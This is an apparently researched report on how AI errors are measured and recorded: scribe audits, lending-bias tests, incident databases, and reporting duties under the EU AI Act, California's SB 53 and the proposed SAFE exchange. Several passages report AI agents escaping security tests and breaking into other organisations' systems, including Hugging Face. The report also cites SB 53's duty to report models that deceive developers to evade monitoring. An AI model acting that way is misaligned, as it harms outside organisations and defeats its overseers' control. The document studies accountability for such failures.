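*One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the measured error rate depends on the reviewer. The study ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial AI scribes, which produced 565 notes. An AI model proposed 13,678 possible errors and kept the 5,898 it considered most important. Two AI reviewers, one of them the same model that had proposed the errors, then tried to reject each one, and a third model settled disagreements. They accepted 618 of the proposed errors, which affected 31% of the notes.

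One note described a physical examination after a telephone call in which the clinician said an examination was impossible. In another case, the patient's name was inaudible and the scribe recorded it as "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy. Access to patient records, which the scribes lacked, might have prevented some mistakes about identity. If invented identities and dates are excluded, the share of affected notes falls to 25%.

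Fox and colleagues then changed only the reviewers' instructions. Reviewers accepted 9.3% of the proposed errors in a sample when told to reject anything they defensibly could, and 79% under a lenient instruction. Depending on the standard, between 28% and 97% of the sampled notes counted as having an error. Two clinicians checked small samples and judged 32 of the 33 accepted errors and all 13 of the rejected ones to be real, so either the strict count was too low or clinicians tend to agree with whatever an AI flags.

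The share of omissions varies just as widely:

| Test | How reviewers found errors | Omissions as a share of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Anderson and colleagues | Checklist of key details | 76% |
| Taylor and colleagues | Physicians' judgment of their own visits | 45% |
| Fox and colleagues | AI reviewers comparing notes with transcripts | 23% |
| *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* | Comparison with a human's record of medication details | 22% |

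A checklist draws attention to what is missing. AI reviewers may be worse at noticing omissions, and a companion paper by Fox and colleagues covers this "omission blindness". The types of error also depend on the task. The last test in the table used scribes that could see video of patients' medicines, and most of the 46 errors were wrong details, such as a drug's strength.

Staff surveys count people rather than notes. In *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, 47% of staff who responded had seen hallucinations. Someone who saw one false line in 500 notes counts as much towards that figure as someone who saw one every day.

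### Matched loan applications

To test a lending model for bias, a researcher can give it two applications that are identical except for the applicant's race, or a name that suggests it. If the model approves only one, income and debt can't explain the difference.

Bowen, Price and colleagues used this method in a 2024 study, *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting*. They took real mortgage applications, varied the race and credit score, and asked several language models for a decision. The models recommended more refusals and higher interest rates for Black applicants than for otherwise identical white applicants, especially when credit scores were low. Telling the models to make unbiased decisions eliminated the gap in approvals and reduced the gap in interest rates. The study is good evidence that a language model can discriminate in this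 task, but it tested general-purpose models from 2023 and 2024, so it can't show how large the gap is in newer models or in the systems lenders use.

Matching applicants in pairs makes bias much easier to detect. Suppose a model refuses only the Black applicant in 6% of pairs, refuses only the white applicant in 1%, and treats both alike in the rest. After about 110 pairs, that five-point gap is twice the typical effect of chance. Without matching, the same confidence requires about 800 applications from each group if the model refuses about half of all applicants.

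A matched test can miss bias that works through details the tester doesn't change. Earnest's scorecard allegedly penalised Black and Hispanic applicants through the default rates at their colleges. A tester who changed only the applicant's name, and not the college, would have got the same score both times.

Outsiders have trouble testing real lenders because knowingly giving a bank false information on a loan application is a federal crime in the United States, so human testers usually ask about loans without formally applying. A lender can run thousands of matched pairs of applications through its own model, but it has little reason to publish a bad result.

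### Comparing tests with incident records

In law, the tests suggest that court records understate misrepresentation, because fabrications are easier to catch and Demir's models often chose a real but wrong holding. Their rates of 38% to 86% aren't comparable with the 6.57% of citations that GPT-5.1 got wrong, because the higher figures apply only to questions with no correct option, while the lower one covers all the citations in complete drafts. Checking whether the real cases that ChatGPT cited in those drafts support the argument would allow a fairer comparison.

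In medicine, the FDA's device reports contain almost nothing about AI scribes, so the public evidence comes mostly from patients and the press. *Her doctor's AI scribe put psychedelic mushrooms in her medical record* (Gefen, 2026) describes a patient who found a false claim of drug use in a medical letter. *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the patient watchdog Healthwatch England found these errors. Patients can recognise such errors by reading the note, but they are less likely to notice a missing symptom. The audits found many omissions by several methods, though they disagree about the share of errors that are omissions. Omissions are therefore probably underrepresented in public cases.

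Doctors' review also changes the mix of errors. The audits mostly count errors in drafts, while patients see the errors that remain after review. If doctors remove most fabrications but overlook most omissions, omissions will make up a larger share of the errors in signed notes than in drafts. Public cases could still consist mostly of fabrications, because patients notice those more easily.

In finance, the matched test and the Earnest settlement both concern unequal treatment, but from different causes. Neither measures how often a bank's chatbot gives customers wrong information, so they can't show the overall mix of errors.

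Some incident databases include test results. The OECD's *Ontario Medical AI Scribes Found to Produce Dangerous Errors and Hallucinations* (2026), for example, is an incident monitor entry about the auditor's report. Anyone comparing tests with incidents would have to remove such entries to avoid counting the same evidence twice.

The best comparison would test the version of the tool that caused the incidents, on the same kind of task, but this is rarely possible. Fox and colleagues couldn't get version numbers for any of the three scribes they tested, and most court orders about lawyers' AI errors don't even name the tool.

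## Which kinds of AI failure the records catch and which they miss

Which AI failures reach any record depends largely on what a person needs to notice each kind. Anyone with a legal database can catch an invented court case by looking it up, but one refusal letter isn't enough to show that a lending model is biased.

| Kind of failure | What someone needs in order to notice it | How long that takes | Record most likely to catch it |
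|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | The output, and somewhere to look up the source or fact | Minutes, once someone checks | Court orders |
| Misrepresentation | The output and the full text of the source | Minutes to hours of reading | Court orders, less reliably |
| Omission | A separate account of what the output should contain, such as a recording of the visit | Often until the missing fact matters, perhaps years later | Audits of AI-written medical notes |
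| Bias | Many decisions sorted by group, or matched test cases | Months or years in ordinary use | Enforcement actions against lenders |
| Drift | Many predictions, and what happened afterwards | As long as the outcomes take, often months | Banks' confidential monitoring of their models |
| Automation bias | What the person would have decided without the AI | May never show in ordinary work | Experiments with doctors |
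| Wrong action by an AI agent | The agent's logs, or damage that someone can see | Minutes if something breaks, much longer if nothing does | Companies' security logs |

The times are rough, and the first two assume that somebody has decided to check.

*From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) collects medical examples of failures that a single patient's file couldn't reveal. One program used past spending on patients to estimate how much care they needed, and it systematically underestimated how ill Black patients were. Another model, used across the American veterans' health system, raised more false alarms over time, but a doctor who received one of those alarms couldn't see the trend.

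Automation bias is even harder to see, because the mistake looks like the professional's own. In a randomised study of 457 clinicians that Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite, a deliberately biased AI lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Reviewers who looked directly for bad advice at 16 Kenyan clinics found actively harmful recommendations from a language model in 115 of 1,469 visits, and 67 of these appeared in the final notes. Some of those clinicians might have made the same decision without the AI. A later trial with 9,691 patients reported no serious harm related to the AI, so records that only include injuries could easily miss errors like these.

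Agent failures can be easy to see, as when an agent deletes a company's code. But if an agent reads confidential files and changes nothing, the files' owner has to find the intrusion in the logs.

Bajaj (2026), in *Evaluation Blindness*, sorted public AI incidents by how soon they came to light. Of the 36 with verifiable sources, 53% were "silent", meaning that only an audit, a complaint or a manual review exposed them, weeks or months later. The sample is small, and the true share is probably higher because silent failures that nobody has found yet are missing from it. A known check, such as looking up each citation in a brief, would have caught many of the silent failures, but nobody had put one in place.

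### Incident databases built from news reports

Two large collections cover all sectors. Members of the public submit cases to the AI Incident Database, and its editors decide which to include. Bajaj reports that the database holds over 600 incidents, but the entry for *LNU v. Blanche* is number 1571, so the collection is probably much larger by now. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, launched its AI Incidents Monitor in 2023 to search the web for media reports and classify them.

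Neither has a steady supply of reports from the companies that make or use AI. McGregor (2026) writes in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* that companies and governments have not contributed their own data to the AI Incident Database as he hoped they would when he founded it eight years earlier. Wei and Heim (2025) write in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* that most of the top contributors come from civil society and that entries often lack the details engineers would need to prevent a repeat.

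A journalist usually needs an event with a date, a person it affected and a document that proves it. A fake citation in a public court order provides all three. A slow decline in a model's accuracy has no single date, and people harmed by a biased model may not know it. A collection built from news therefore overrepresents fabrications and underrepresents omissions, biased decisions and slow declines in accuracy.

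It also contains many cases in which the AI worked as its user intended. McGregor mentions that the Guardian used his database's analysis to report that deepfake fraud had reached "industrial scale". A convincing fake video of a company's finance chief does serious harm, but the software didn't make an error. Anyone who wants to know how AI fails has to remove such cases first.

News coverage also changes independently of the number of failures. *Mata v. Avianca* made headlines around the world, but few newspapers will report the 2,335th case in Charlotin's database. A count of news stories could show fake citations declining in a year when judges saw more of them. Entries also vary in how many failures they cover. The OECD's monitor has an entry for the Ontario audit, in which all 20 scribes made errors, while an entry in the AI Incident Database may cover one lawyer's brief.

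Merging the collections would be complicated. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) surveys 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents and finds that they collect different information and sort harms into incompatible categories. Someone who finds a flaw that affects a dozen companies may have to fill out a separate form for each. The paper also presents a tool that prepares one report for many recipients, but in July 2026 it was a demonstration that could deliver reports to only a few organisations.

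Researchers can estimate how complete some aviation records are. Wei and Heim cite a study estimating that 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and birds or other wildlife reach the FAA's reporting systems. Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added information to another 7%. Such overlap helps researchers judge how much each source misses. News stories about AI are much less useful for this because many of them repeat the same original source.

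### Why the safer system can have more reports

Since the number of recorded errors depends on how often people use a system and how readily its errors surface, a reliable system can have the worse record. Here is an example with invented numbers:

| | Legal research tool | Medical scribe |
|---|---|---|
| Uses | 2 million | 1 million |
| Error rate | 1% | 5% |
| Errors | 20,000 | 50,000 |
| Share that surface | 1 in 40 | 1 in 1,000 |
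| Reports | 500 | 50 |

The legal tool errs only a fifth as often as the scribe but has ten times as many reports. Even after adjusting for how often people use each tool, the legal tool wrongly appears five times as error-prone, with 250 reports per million uses compared with the scribe's 50.

Comparing error counts fairly across fields requires knowing what share of errors surface in each, which can't be determined from the records. Deliberate tests can measure error rates directly, but a 1% rate in citations and a 5% rate in clinical notes are still hard to compare because the tasks and the consequences of errors differ. Reported error counts are more useful for comparing two versions of the same tool in the same hospital, where staff are about equally likely to notice and report an error in either.

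### Europe's reporting duty for high-risk AI

Lawmakers have begun to require reports about AI itself, whatever the sector. The EU's AI Act applies its strictest rules to "high-risk" systems, such as those that decide whether a person is creditworthy. The European Commission's *Article 73* requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to report serious incidents to the authorities of the country where they happened. The deadline is 15 days after the company learns of the incident, 10 days for a death, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The company must also investigate, and it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could hide the cause.

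The Act defines a serious incident by its result, so a near miss generally doesn't count. The AI must have led, directly or indirectly, to a death or serious harm to health, serious harm to property or the environment, an irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights.

The duty is also narrower in fields that already have reporting rules. For medical devices, Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental rights, because other EU law already covers injuries. The duty is similarly limited in finance, where A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* gives discriminatory loan approvals as an example of what a firm would have to report. That could bring a case like Earnest's to a regulator without an investigation, but only if the company knew about the discrimination, since the deadlines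 run from the day someone becomes aware of it. Earnest allegedly never tested for it.

#### Is it in force?

According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), most of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. But in July 2026, an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk systems. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.

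The amended text, reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, postpones three sections of Chapter III. The reporting duty is in Article 73, which is part of Chapter IX, so Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* treats it as already applicable to AI in regulated products. A company could argue that no system formally qualifies as "high-risk" yet, because the section that defines the term is postponed. Another postponed section contains the duty of hospitals, banks and other users to tell the provider about serious incidents. In practice, few reports are likely before December 2027.

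Makers of the most powerful general-purpose models already have a separate duty to report serious incidents and what they are doing about them. The Commission published a form for these reports in November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*.

#### Who sees the reports, and who gets protection

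Article 73 doesn't require anyone to publish reports. The national authority passes them to the Commission, and the Act's confidentiality rules limit what officials can disclose. For some systems, including those a company builds on its own general-purpose model, reports go to the Commission's AI Office instead.

Reporting gives companies no immunity from penalties or lawsuits. The authority has to take appropriate measures, which can include a recall, within seven days of receiving a report. The Act does protect employees who report violations from retaliation, by extending the EU's whistleblower law to them.

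The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) includes early warning and accountability among the aims of the reporting duty. Wei and Heim found that few reporting systems in other industries pursue both learning and accountability, because a company that expects a fine has reason to report as little as possible. They suggest separate systems for the two aims, much as aviation has NASA's voluntary scheme alongside the FAA's mandatory reports.

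### California's reporting duty

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and applies to developers of "frontier" models, defined as those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

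The law covers only extreme events. Developers must report harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law sets at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. They must also report losing control of a model, or having one stolen, if this leads to injury. Even if no one is injured, they must report a model that deceives them to get around their monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

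A fake citation, a false line in a patient's record or a biased refusal would fall far below these thresholds. Members of the public can also send reports, but all reports are exempt from the state's public records law. From 2027, the office must publish an anonymised yearly summary. SB 53 protects certain employees who raise safety concerns but gives companies no immunity for reporting.

The United States has no equivalent federal duty. McGregor describes H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in June 2026 that would define terms such as "safety incident" and "adverse event" and begin with voluntary reporting. According to Wei and Heim, China has required companies to report illegal content since 2023, but whether output is illegal has little to do with whether it is accurate.

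### SAFE, a voluntary exchange

In August 2026, companies including Nvidia, Cisco and CrowdStrike proposed a voluntary system called the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). Their alliance has more than 120 members. The proposal came after AI agents escaped from security tests and got into other organisations' computers. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) names NASA's aviation reporting scheme as an example of how an industry can learn from confidential reports.

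Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) lists incidents that members would have to report, including an AI system entering another organisation's computers without permission, exposing confidential information, or continuing to probe a live target after its operator suspects the probing is unauthorised. Members would also have to report some near misses. A member would tell affected organisations as soon as possible, send SAFE a confidential report within four business days, publish a preliminary account within 30 days where appropriate, and report on repairs within 90 days. Cybersecurity Dive also reports a 72-hour deadline for telling customers.

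The draft would require members to report an incident even if the agent had misunderstood its situation. If an agent attacked a real company because it took the target for a simulation, that belief "may explain an incident, but it does not remove the duty to report it".

Members would also preserve the agent's instructions, the record of its steps and the permissions it had. Justin Boitano of Nvidia compared the software that runs an agent, and monitors everything it does, to a flight recorder. But flight recorders belong to a different part of aviation safety from NASA's scheme, which relies on what people choose to write. Flight recorders serve accident investigators, who have legal powers to obtain the data, whereas SAFE would have no such powers.

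Wei and Heim's framework has seven dimensions, which make it easier to compare SAFE with the two laws:

| Dimension | Article 73 | SB 53 | SAFE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Early warning and accountability | State oversight of extreme risks | Learning |
| Who reports to whom | Providers to national authorities or the AI Office | Frontier developers, and optionally the public, to the state | Members to SAFE |
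| Type of incident | Harm to health, infrastructure, rights, property or the environment | Catastrophic harm, loss of control, theft of models, deception | Security |
| Must harm have happened? | Yes | Usually | No |
| Compulsory? | Yes | Yes, for developers | Only for those who join |
| Who learns the reporter's identity | Authorities | State officials | SAFE, at least at first |
| What happens next | Company investigates and authority acts | State reviews and publishes a yearly summary | SAFE analyses reports and recommends controls |

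SAFE covers near misses, which is an advantage because both laws mostly apply only after harm has occurred. But because it is limited to security, it would collect wrong actions by agents and very little about the other six kinds of failure, such as a scribe omitting a patient's allergy from a note.

In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues propose that reporting at first be compulsory only for narrowly defined, severe events and voluntary for lesser harms. They worry that a broad or vague duty would either discourage people from taking part or overwhelm the authority with poor reports. The drawback is that most omissions and biased decisions would fall into the voluntary tier, where companies have the least reason to look for them.

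The industry would also like to keep voluntary information sharing separate from mandatory reporting. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a presentation by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, warns against voluntary exchanges that accidentally trigger a duty to report. Separating the two may well encourage companies to be open with one another, but it would also let them discuss a flaw without telling a regulator.

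### Should companies that report get immunity?

SAFE offers no legal protection to members that disclose damaging details. The alliance still expects companies to take part because they already share information about cyberattacks. An Nvidia security executive told Axios there had been "very little pushback" on the draft, though it is easier for companies to agree to a draft than to hand over evidence of their own failures.

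McGregor explains that companies may hold back because a list of harms their AI has caused is as useful to anyone suing them as it is to their engineers. In March 2026, a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, and about 2,000 similar lawsuits were pending. Many companies therefore keep bug reports and user complaints but avoid describing anything as a harm or an incident. McGregor wants the AI industry to adopt aviation's habit of treating a first failure as a chance to learn.

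In the meantime, he advises companies to have their lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements without adding to the companies' liability. That could make products safer, but it could also leave outsiders with even less to read, as happened after data breaches, when lawyers told investigators not to put recommendations in writing.

Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former United Nations official, draws on his own experience to support confidential reporting. In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, he recalls flying into restricted airspace because another radio call had blocked part of an instruction. He reported the incident because the report went to NASA, which couldn't punish him and had no commercial interest. He argues that SAFE has no equivalent of NASA, since its members would run it and governments would only observe. He wants reports to stay confidential and the lessons to be public,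 and he doesn't want the company involved to decide alone what is safe to publish.

One reader of the article, Justin Philip Flores, objected that AI companies are in a different position from pilots. Air traffic controllers can see an aircraft in the wrong place whether or not the pilot reports it. With AI, he wrote, the public knew nothing about recent incidents until the companies chose to disclose them. His examples include OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. That case only partly supports him, because Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, five days before OpenAI disclosed it. His point is stronger for agents that misbehave inside their own developer's systems, where there is no outside victim to notice.

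Kaplow and Shavell's model supports the objection, since a company that holds the only logs is unlikely to be caught and has little to fear from staying silent. If immunity is generous enough to persuade the company to report anyway, it may avoid paying for harm it could have prevented.

Pilots also get much less protection than some AI companies would want. Their immunity covers only a regulator's penalty for an unintentional mistake and doesn't stop anyone from suing the airline. An equally narrow immunity for AI companies might waive a regulator's fine if the company reported promptly, kept complete logs and let independent investigators read them, while victims kept their right to sue. This would remove only part of the deterrent to reporting, since the companies McGregor describes mainly fear lawsuits. But it would give outsiders evidence they can't get now.

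Legal protection is easier to justify for outside researchers than for companies. Longpre and Appel (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, write that many researchers who find flaws in AI systems don't report them, or tell only one of the affected companies, partly because they lack legal protection. Longpre and Appel have drafted wording that developers can adopt to protect good-faith research. The objection to immunity for companies has little force here, because outside researchers didn't build the system and don't control the evidence. Others can often confirm the flaw by repeating the test.
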